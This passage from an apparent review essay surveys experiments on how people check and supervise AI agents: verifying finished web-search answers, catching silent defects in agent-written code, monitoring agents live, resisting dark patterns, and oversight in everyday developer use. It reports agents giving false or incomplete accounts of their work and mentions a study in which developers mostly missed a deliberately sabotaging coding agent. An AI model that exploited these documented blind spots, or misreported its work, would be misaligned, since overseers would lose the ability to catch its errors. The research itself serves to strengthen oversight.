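The specification performed much better, but each design had its own set of tasks, and some errors were easier to suspect than others. One wrong answer in the specification set was that no gym within 200 metres of New York's Tompkins Square Park offered a class before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt on sight. One wrong answer in the flowchart set was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, which few people outside biology would question. The gap between the designs could therefore come largely from the tasks.

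People also spent about a third longer with the specification than with the other summaries, and may have found more errors because they looked for longer. But time can't explain all the differences between summaries, because on wrong answers people spent less time with the citation summary than with the flowchart and caught more errors.

On average, participants ranked the full trace last when asked which display they preferred. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the trace came first because of its detail. Participants also went back to the trace eight times from the specification, compared with four times from the flowchart and twice from the citation summary. Some found the checklist hard to follow without knowing what the agent had done and in what order.

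### Accepting an answer because the process looks reasonable

Six of the 12 people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This was the most common reason people gave for trusting a wrong answer, and it may help explain why they did worst with the flowchart, which emphasised process the most.

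A sensible process is poor evidence of a correct answer because an agent can make mistakes while following a good plan. One task asked for the worst-rated Ted Danson series that ran for more than one season and was available on Amazon Prime Video. A good plan is to list his series, look up their ratings, check which ones Amazon has, and pick the lowest-rated. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the right answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A summary of that plan would look the same whether the agent had covered every series or skipped one.

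Looking at the process did help people find faults in the agent's plan. When the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, one participant noticed that it never checked whether the reviewers had any. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this but not a misread page.

Other people trusted an answer because it came with evidence, without checking what the evidence showed. One accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Several did not open all the screenshots attached to a claim. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, an agent's reasons helped people because they could compare those reasons with messages from a commander. A reviewer who sees only a tidy sequence of steps can't make such a comparison without checking the website.

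### The redesigned interface

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. The old display had the same trace and screenshots without these aids.

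Twelve new participants each used both displays, judging two right and two wrong answers with each. All the answers came from real runs of the agent. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use a web browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the old display and 77 per cent with the new one.

The published averages imply how many errors people caught:

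1. Twelve people judged four answers with each display, which makes 48 judgements per display, half of them on wrong answers.
2. The exact accuracy figures, 72.92 and 77.08 per cent, correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48.
3. With the new display, the results table has no entry for right answers that people rejected. They must therefore have accepted all 24 right answers, so the other 13 correct judgements were errors they caught.
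4. With the old display, the table does have such an entry. Its average confidence of 1.50 and standard deviation of 0.71 fit two judgements, with ratings of 1 and 2. People therefore accepted 22 right answers, which again leaves 13 errors caught.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
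| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |

These counts are inferred, but the timing data support them. Weighting the average time for each kind of judgement by these counts gives overall averages of 232.87 and 221.28 seconds, which exactly match the published figures.

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the old one, so the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Pooling everyone's judgements gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the old display and 2.2 for the new one, but this apparent gain also depends on those two judgements, which people made with very little confidence.

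Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they accepted too many of the wrong ones. They caught 13 of 24 errors. Tossing a coin would have caught about as many, but it would also have rejected about half of the right answers, more than participants did.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that people found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a large improvement to a very slight slowdown, so the speed gain is plausible but uncertain.

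### More confidence in wrong answers

The new display made people more confident when they were wrong. The table gives their average ratings.

| What the person did | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Confidence in missed errors rose by 1.18 points, or 0.85 standard deviations after a correction for small samples. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 11 misses with each display as independent, although one person could contribute more than one.

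With the old display, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. This difference was a useful warning sign, and it disappeared with the new display. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about the summaries that agents write, says the redesign improved confidence more than accuracy. The counts support a harsher reading, because people became more confident without catching more errors.

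The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made all the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so the display showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. This is a fair imitation of a tool that relies on the agent's own report, but the study did not test whether independently checked ticks would help. It also did not test a working system, which would add mistakes of its own.

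Participants tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 verified clear-cut parts such as the arithmetic, and some missed an error elsewhere. Two of the four wrong answers were wrong because the agent had left something out. It named one member of Apple's board when three met the description, and it reported that no film met a set of criteria when one did. Highlighting cannot mark a page the agent never opened. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search was complete.

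### Other displays for finished work

A similar pattern appeared in a study with a different interface. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first labelled every step in 96 finished runs by web agents. On average, only about 3 of 12 steps contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the useful pages and opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so the reviewer can click around in them.

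Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and alternated between HANSEL and a plainer display, both of which let them read the full trace. They had to submit the right answer as well as spot any error. They corrected 61 per cent of wrong answers with the plain display and 68 per cent with HANSEL, which fits 17 and 19 out of 28. Overall accuracy rose from 75 to 82 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With HANSEL, people reached correct answers in 130 seconds instead of 168, and their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

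HANSEL picks its pages automatically, so the result does not depend on researchers annotating pages carefully. Zhang and colleagues also saw something like the trust that Magentic-UI's users placed in a reasonable process. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

Better displays have produced larger gains on easier tasks. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to school maths problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted mistake. People who read plain text detected 73.5 per cent of the errors, and those who used an interactive diagram detected 85.6 per cent. Each solution had only four to seven steps, and the problem contained everything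 needed to check it. Someone checking an agent's web search has more to read and may also have to find facts that the agent missed.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows a coding agent's trace as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, such as where an error had occurred. They got 95 per cent right with the diagram and 76 per cent with ordinary logs, and took less than half the time with the diagram. The diagram helped people navigate a trace, but asking where an error occurred tells them that there is one, so such questions don't test whether they can decide if anything is wrong.

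*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail, found that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. A reader would still have to recognise that contradiction among many irrelevant steps. In the other 28 per cent, even a perfect reader would have found no such evidence in the record before the failure.

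### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues studied people's checking in more detail. Their 36 participants had at least basic Python skills, and each used a coding agent to write six short functions for a fictional gym. Each function had to pass a set of built-in tests before participants could submit it. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic behaviour.

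Each participant had two tasks of each type:

- The agent wrote correct code, which passed the tests.
- The agent wrote code with a silent defect, which also passed the tests.
- The agent wrote code with a visible failure, which failed the tests and came with a comment that exposed the problem.

In one task, the function had to add up what each gym member owed. The silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

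The researchers combined messages to the agent, test runs and edits to trace how far each participant got with each silent defect. Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had a usable result.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the tasks that dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | – |
| Person checked beyond the built-in tests | 65 | 6 relied on the passing tests alone |
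| Person checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 had only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example; in the other 2, the person fixed the defect by another route |
| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 had checks for a different risk |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had evidence that the person misread |
| Person fixed the defect | 26 | 4 had a defect that the person recognised but did not fix |

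Participants fixed 28 defects (39 per cent), including two that they fixed another way, and missed or did not fix the other 43.

People did some extra checking in more than nine out of ten tasks, and they seldom failed because they had skipped it altogether. But much of their checking could not have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code, or had it write tests and then ran them without working out what they covered. A log of how often supervisors run tests or open files would therefore make their oversight look much better than it was.

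The fix rate also varied widely between defects. People fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 tasks. In another task, the function had to merge overlapping gym classes, but the defect made it merge back-to-back classes too. Only one person in 12 fixed that defect, although the mistake was a single comparison sign. With different defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20 or 60 per cent.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Mitchell and colleagues worry that supervisors will lose the skills they no longer practise, which is more serious if those skills help people find errors.

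### Where awareness failed

Neither group of researchers used Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but many of the failures they recorded fit them.

| Point of failure | Magentic-UI | Silent defects in code |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | In three attempts, the person did not notice that the agent had estimated the youth price | In 34 tasks, no check produced evidence of the defect |
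| Level 2, understanding | Six people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable | In 5 tasks, the person had the evidence but misread it |
| Level 3, forecasting | Not tested | Not tested |
| After awareness | Three people noticed the estimated price but did not get the right answer | In 4 tasks, the person recognised the defect but did not fix it |

Most of the coding failures count as Level 1 because participants never saw the function give a wrong result. But the faulty line was on the screen the whole time, and revealing the error took enough understanding to think of testing a refund. This fits Endsley's point that people's goals and expectations guide what they look for. A brighter display of the code would probably not have helped these participants much, but a note that no test had included a refund might have.

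These studies omit Level 3 because a finished agent has no next action to predict. They therefore provide no evidence about whether a trace helps live supervisors judge how long they have to step in.

### Confidence and body signals as warnings

After each task, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 per cent) where they failed to fix a silent defect. (The number of tasks in which no evidence appeared was also 34, by coincidence.) In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. A manager would therefore have learned very little from these ratings about whether a defect had been fixed.

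A larger experiment found the same problem with smaller pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge assertions, statements of what should be true at a certain point in a program. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

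People's own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because people who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than others.

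Successful tasks also took longer, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and contained a larger share of time without typing. The researchers suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. But some of the extra time was probably a result of finding a defect, since people then had to fix it.

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Across all silent-defect tasks, people's eyes came to rest on fewer points per minute when they succeeded. Among the 16 people who had one success and one failure, the pattern reversed. Heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish successes from failures, or tasks with defects from tasks without them. The researchers averaged these signals over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone saw the faulty line. The results do not support using such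 sensors to tell when a supervisor has stopped paying proper attention.

### Feedback and visible failures

Participants did six tasks in two rounds of three, and learned how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but when they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it more often (in 19 of 20 tasks, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round).

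Feedback, practice or suspicion could explain this. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Two-thirds of the tasks had a defect, so the suspicion was justified. Ordinary users seldom get a report on the errors they missed, and their agents are presumably wrong less often. The 28 per cent from the first round may therefore be closer to everyday performance than the 51 per cent from the second. Confidence barely changed between rounds, even though many people had just learned that their code was wrong.

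The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success can make people relax, much as steady automation made people less vigilant in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator.

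That comparison is fragile, however, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The difference did remain after the researchers adjusted for some defects being much harder than others. Overall, people fixed a little under 40 per cent of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round. This comparison is also limited, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

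### What the trace itself contributed

Everyone in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study and everyone who tested HANSEL had the full trace. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants all worked from the finished code and the agent's messages. None of these experiments had a group that saw the agent's answer without a trace, so they can compare ways of presenting a trace but can't show whether having one helps.

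The omission matters because reviewers can find errors in other ways. Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study used the browser to do the task themselves, which the researchers think may have made the two displays' results more similar. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people using the plain display went straight to the browser in about a quarter of the trials they got right. Others followed the trace and repeated the agent's searches one by one.

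The existing results don't show how many errors people would have caught with only the answers and a browser. If they would also have caught about 13 of 24, the trace added nothing to detection, though it might still have saved time. If they would have caught five, the trace accounted for most of the errors people found.

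## Experiments on watching an agent while it acts

Experiments on live monitoring are harder to interpret than experiments on finished work, because the supervisor can change what the agent does next. If fewer errors remain in the final work, the supervisor may have caught more errors, or the agent may have made fewer.

### Preventing errors and catching them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, testing four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. (This is not the team that tested language models as checkers of restaurant recommendations.) The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

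The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much.

Invented numbers show why the difference matters.

| Arrangement | Problematic actions | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
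|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 |
| The agent makes fewer errors | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 |
| The supervisor corrects more of them | 20 | 14 (70%) | 6 |

Both changes halve the number of uncorrected errors, but only the one in the last row makes the supervisor more effective. Chen and colleagues' result looks more like the middle row. A company that counted only uncorrected errors might wrongly conclude that its supervisors had become more watchful.

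The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of planning. A plan lets people remove the mistakes they can foresee, such as a search for the wrong dates, so the remaining errors are rarer and may be harder to catch. The visual search experiments suggest that people are more reluctant to report problems when problems are rarer. A strategy like planning could therefore improve supervision somewhat without raising the share of errors that people correct.

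Participants' accounts suggest that whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. In the hotel example, the click on "Saver" looks much like the clicks before and after it. No strategy was best on every measure of how people felt about the agent, and the clearest differences were in trust.

### Editing the plan and approving each action

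*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested users' involvement in planning separately from their involvement in the actions. In it, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card debt, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no money moved, and the researchers knew the correct sequence of actions for each one.

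The agent first wrote a numbered plan. In two of the four conditions, participants could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps, while in the other two the plan went ahead unchanged. The agent then turned each main step into an action with the details filled in. In two conditions, participants could approve that action, give feedback on it, or replace it with their own, and in the other two it ran automatically. Participants were therefore involved at both stages in one condition, at one stage in two conditions, and at neither stage in the fourth.

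Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and wrong actions, which could improve the results. It also made the work more demanding, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. It did not help people judge when to trust the agent, although He and colleagues had expected it to. They reasoned that editing a plan is like debugging a program and might put people in a critical frame of mind. They think people trusted faulty plans because the plans seemed plausible.

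A plan could seem plausible and still fail because each main step could produce only one action. Given a step such as "check the debt and pay it", the agent might check the debt and never pay. The step makes sense to a reader, who can find the fault only by remembering the one-action limit. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial, but ordinary users often have no such description of how their agent works.

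The measure of trust may have hidden some changes in how much participants trusted the agent. After each stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. This score is the percentage of correct trust judgments, so it has the same weakness as percent correct for steps. If taking part made people more suspicious of everything, they would reject more wrong results but also more right ones, and their score might not change.

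The fall in confidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. By contrast, the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in wrong answers. Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence falls more when the agent is wrong than when it is right.

This suggests that close involvement is not enough to produce good judgement, since a person who approves every action is about as involved as a supervisor can be. However, the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. Newer agents write better plans, so users have fewer faults to fix and more chances to introduce errors into something that was already right.

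### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A dark pattern is a web design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data with advertisers. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks, each with a different dark pattern. They first had six agents do the tasks alone. The most successful was Operator, then OpenAI's browsing agent, which avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five.

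Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about dark patterns. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan as text in one panel and its actions in the other. They could pause the recording, let it run to show that they approved, or skip the task to show that they didn't.

On ten of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. On four designs everyone avoided it in both conditions, and on two the rate fell. The paper's count of 14 improvements includes the four ties. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so the two falls and several of the rises could easily be due to chance.

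These figures compare people working alone with people supervising a capable agent. They do not show how much the supervisor added to what the agent would have done alone. The table gives a rough idea of this by sorting the designs by how Operator behaved when it worked alone. It averages the published rates, with equal weight for each design.

| What Operator did alone | Number of designs | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
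|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All designs | 16 | 72% | 85% |

Nearly half of the total improvement came from the 11 designs that Operator had avoided without help, where the supervisors had almost nothing to add. On two of those designs, the supervisors did slightly worse than Operator had alone, because one person fell for the manipulation in each case.

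A supervisor could make a difference only in the other five designs, where the measured effect depends on how one scores a pause. With a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation 85 per cent of the time. Alone, it avoided all 16 if stopping to ask counts as success, but only 69 per cent if stopping counts as failure. Neither scoring is quite fair, because the outcome of a pause is unknown until somebody answers. A better baseline would be a run in which the software approved every request automatically, since any improvement on that would come from the supervisor.

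Operator's requests for confirmation may have helped people by showing them where to look. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. Avoidance rose from 33 to 80 per cent on the design with a ticked box and from 45 to 82 per cent on the one with confusingly worded questions.

Asking for confirmation did not solve every problem, however. One site misled people into thinking that they had to create an account. Only 40 per cent avoided this when working alone, and only 25 per cent did so when supervising. People who worked alone said it seemed normal because websites often require an account. A supervisor with the same belief will say yes when the agent asks, because the request does not include the fact that the account is optional.

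### Better results with less awareness

After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They said no 66 per cent of the time when supervising Operator and 59 per cent of the time when working alone. With 22 people doing eight tasks each way, the difference is roughly 12 answers in 176, which could be due to chance. But participants also rated the designs as less deceptive when supervising, and their interview comments suggest that the difference was real.

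Several participants looked only at what the agent looked at, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Four admitted focusing on the product the agent had chosen and overlooking the manipulation attached to others. Two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. Another said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

Their results could improve anyway because the agent's route through a website avoided many of the traps. Suppose a shop puts a false "only two left" label on an expensive brand of bin bags, and the agent picks a cheaper brand. A shopper working alone sees the label and may buy the expensive brand. The supervisor never sees the label and reports no manipulation, but still ends up with the cheaper bags, so they have lost nothing that mattered to the task.

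The agents often failed to detect the manipulation too. In the first phase, none of the six agents mentioned a manipulation on more than six of the 16 sites, though they avoided manipulations on many more. They tended to choose the first or easiest option, which sometimes happened to be the safe one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, resisted an emotional sales pitch and explained only that it had chosen the first item with a reasonable price. A supervisor who read that explanation would not have learned about the pitch, and would have had no warning if the first item had been the trap.

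Supervisors also avoided some manipulations they had not identified, because they stopped the agent for unrelated reasons. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

That caution may account for much of the benefit. Every site contained a dark pattern, so the experiment couldn't measure how often supervisors would raise false alarms on harmless sites. A supervisor who skipped nearly every task would have scored very well. In signal detection terms, people may have become more willing to raise an alarm without getting any better at telling bad pages from good ones.

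Lower awareness did sometimes cause problems. One participant accepted the bin bags that Operator chose, then went back to the website and saw that the bags might be too small. If they hadn't gone back, they would have bought bags they didn't want, because they had judged one product without seeing the alternatives. The study's main measure would not have counted this as a failure, since Operator had not fallen for a trick.

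The interface probably contributed. Eight people described switching between the plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. One wondered whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Guessing at the agent's reasons leaves people with less attention for the page.

More text would not necessarily solve this. One participant wanted the agent to highlight important terms instead of displaying a long account of its thoughts. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people who built prototype agents found the agent's reasoning most useful for understanding a run afterwards, rather than during it. They were designers examining their own prototypes, so ordinary users may differ. Still, an explanation that takes ten seconds to read may distract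 a supervisor during a run, even if it is worth reading afterwards.

An agent's reasoning can also show a mistake in a way that is easy to miss. On the site with the ticked box, two of the other agents noted that the box was already ticked and left it alone, and one of them gave the tick as its reason for doing nothing. A supervisor could have caught the mistake by reading that line. But the line looks routine, and the supervisor would have had to remember that the user never agreed to share any data.

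Using recordings limits what the experiment can show about live monitoring. Tang and colleagues chose them to avoid long waits and to give everyone the same agent behaviour, which made the comparison cleaner. But participants could pause whenever they liked, and no real money or data was at stake. Participants could stop Operator but not redirect it, so the study did not test whether people can correct a mistake once they find it.

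### Pausing after each change

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them instead of reviewing the finished result. Before starting a task, the paper's Microsoft Excel agent, Pista, lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

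At each pause, a side panel explains what Pista did and why, and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version so the user can compare the two.

Some of these features came from a trial of a simpler version with eight people. Five of them understood the present step but hesitated to correct it because they could not predict how the change would affect later steps, a gap in Level 3 situation awareness. All eight wanted help deciding what to check. Highlighting every changed cell helped little with this, because one formula can fill hundreds of cells. Pista therefore displays the formula itself, which a user can check once.

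Sixteen people then did one task with Pista and another with a plainer version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating revenue or removing duplicates.

| | Pista | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
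| Relevant points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The paper reports statistically significant differences only for the last two rows. People could say more about what Pista had done, and they corrected it with shorter instructions. But they met only slightly more of the requirements, and about half went unmet in both conditions.

The difference in issues detected was 34 against 28 over all the sessions. Pista itself had pointed out some of those issues, and five participants said that its list of decisions drew their attention to discrepancies they would have missed. That feature is useful, but it is not evidence that watching the steps made people better at finding errors. The agent also worked live and could make different mistakes in each session, so the counts can't be turned into hit rates without knowing how many errors there were to find.

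Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors with Pista that they would have missed in a review afterwards, but the measured difference is too small to establish this. Participants did say so, and the walkthrough drew one person's attention to a formatting decision they would not have thought to check. However, people can't easily know what they would have found under other conditions.

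The richer explanations are the most interesting result because they are the closest these experiments come to testing situation awareness. After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and two researchers counted the steps, mechanisms, formulas, errors and specific cells they mentioned. This measure is better than a self-rating because it requires people to produce some knowledge. But unlike a probe, it has no fixed questions with right or wrong answers, so the score depends on how much a person says.

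Pista also displayed much of the information that earned participants points, so someone who had just read a formula and its explanation could repeat them without having judged whether the formula was right. People who used the plainer version talked mainly about errors. They may have known less about the process but still focused on what a supervisor most needs to find.

Many participants did not use the evidence in the side panel. Only six of the 16 used the feature that displayed formulas and data ranges, and ten used the explanations, while 15 used the branches, which let them move between steps and versions. Supervisors have to look at a formula before it can help them correct an error, and most participants may not have done so.

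Trust may be part of the reason. One participant said that because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The researchers present greater trust as a benefit of taking part. It would be one if Pista had been more accurate, but about half of the requirements were unmet, so there was plenty left to check. This is only one person's comment, but a better trace could lead to less checking in this way.

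Pista comes close to testing whether a visible process helps, because the comparison group got only a summary at the end. But that group also had no pauses, suggested questions, branches or way to correct a single step. If Pista had clearly improved error detection, it would have been hard to tell which of these differences was responsible.

The agents waited for Pista's users, for the participants in the RoboLeader experiments, and for the people who approved each action in He and colleagues' experiment, so none of them had to notice a problem in time to interrupt. If people still struggle under these conditions, there is little reason to expect them to do better when the agent does not wait.

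### Supervising several agents at once

Developers who run several coding agents must first decide which one to look at. Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot to help with this. It adds three tools to a developer's usual software: a planner that shows which tasks depend on others, a logger that records what each agent does, and a dashboard that summarises progress and picks out the agents that need attention. Sixteen developers completed matched sets of short coding tasks with and without ParallelPilot.

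With ParallelPilot, the 16 participants completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate. At their busiest, they supervised an average of one more agent than before, yet they reported that keeping track took less effort and that they switched contexts less. They also rated their awareness more highly, and 14 of them preferred ParallelPilot to their current tools. But their sense of control and their ratings of how well they had redirected the agents did not change significantly.

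The gain in output is large, but it is weak evidence about error detection. The planner may have helped developers avoid conflicts between tasks, and running an extra agent would raise output by itself. Long and colleagues tested the three tools together, so the experiment can't show how much the dashboard contributed. They also didn't report how many seeded errors developers caught or missed.

The improvement in awareness is also less certain than the improvement in output. Self-ratings such as SART tend to follow workload and confidence more closely than actual knowledge, so a dashboard that makes the work feel calmer could raise the ratings even if developers know no more about what their agents are doing. The developers quite possibly did know more, since the dashboard was built to show what the agents were doing, but asking them about each agent's task and next action would have tested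 this directly.

ParallelPilot may still have affected intervention, because an experiment with 16 people can easily miss a moderate improvement. The experiment also relied on participants' own judgements of their success, and a developer who has redirected an agent badly may not realise it.

Such a dashboard will probably help most with problems that produce a signal, such as when an agent stalls or is waiting for an answer. An agent that has misunderstood its task and is writing the wrong code may look the same as one that is doing well. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar difference in finished code, where people readily noticed failures that the tests exposed but often missed silent defects. In the 2026 experiment *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers each spent about five hours working with a deliberately harmful coding agent, and 94 per cent did not notice the sabotage.

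A developer who goes from three agents to four also has a quarter less time for each one, unless the dashboard saves enough effort to make up for it. ParallelPilot's users reported that it did save effort, but they could have spent the time saved on checking code or on starting more work. The higher output and the extra agent suggest that they spent at least some of it on starting more work.

Long and colleagues' interviews help explain why awareness rose without a clear gain in control. A developer who knows that an agent is halfway through a task, or that it needs a reply, knows where to look. But the developer also needs to see the code and how it fits the rest of the program to judge whether the agent has taken the right approach and to tell it what to do instead. Long and colleagues suggest that future tools should let developers move quickly from the overview to the code and its context.

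## How people supervise agents in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to spend a session judging an agent's work. In ordinary use, supervisors don't have to look at the trace, and evidence from interviews, surveys and usage logs suggests that many do little more than glance at it. Most of this evidence comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

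### How often developers watch

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits on the agent before a task, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with it and split the job into small pieces. They sometimes watched it run. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which they discussed more than the other three.

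People rarely watched agents in real time. Most never chose to read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at the log skimmed it. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks explain this, because an agent finishes them before there is much to watch. If so, the finding may already be dated, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025 and the longest runs grew longer afterward. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

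In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked on their own projects with an agent. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers used these diagrams to adapt an older account of supervisory control by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who had studied people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots.

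| Sheridan's stage | With a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, which now also serves as the agent's first instruction |
| Monitor | Monitor while the agent runs, Wait while doing something else, and Review when it finishes |
| Intervene and Teach | Teach, by prompting the agent to correct its work, or Manual Fix, by correcting it oneself |
| Learn | Update Assets, by writing lessons into files that will guide the agent next time |

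Developers insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran. Another read for a while, left, came back, and stopped the agent if something looked wrong. Park and colleagues had shown everyone Sheridan's stages beforehand, which may have influenced the diagrams. But those stages don't include Wait, so the developers presumably added it from their own experience.

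Supervisors catch fewer errors live if they read the trace for only part of the time they wait for the agent. Suppose a supervisor catches 60 per cent of the errors that occur while they are reading, but reads only a third of the time and never scrolls back. If errors are equally likely at any moment, the supervisor catches about 20 per cent of them before the agent finishes.

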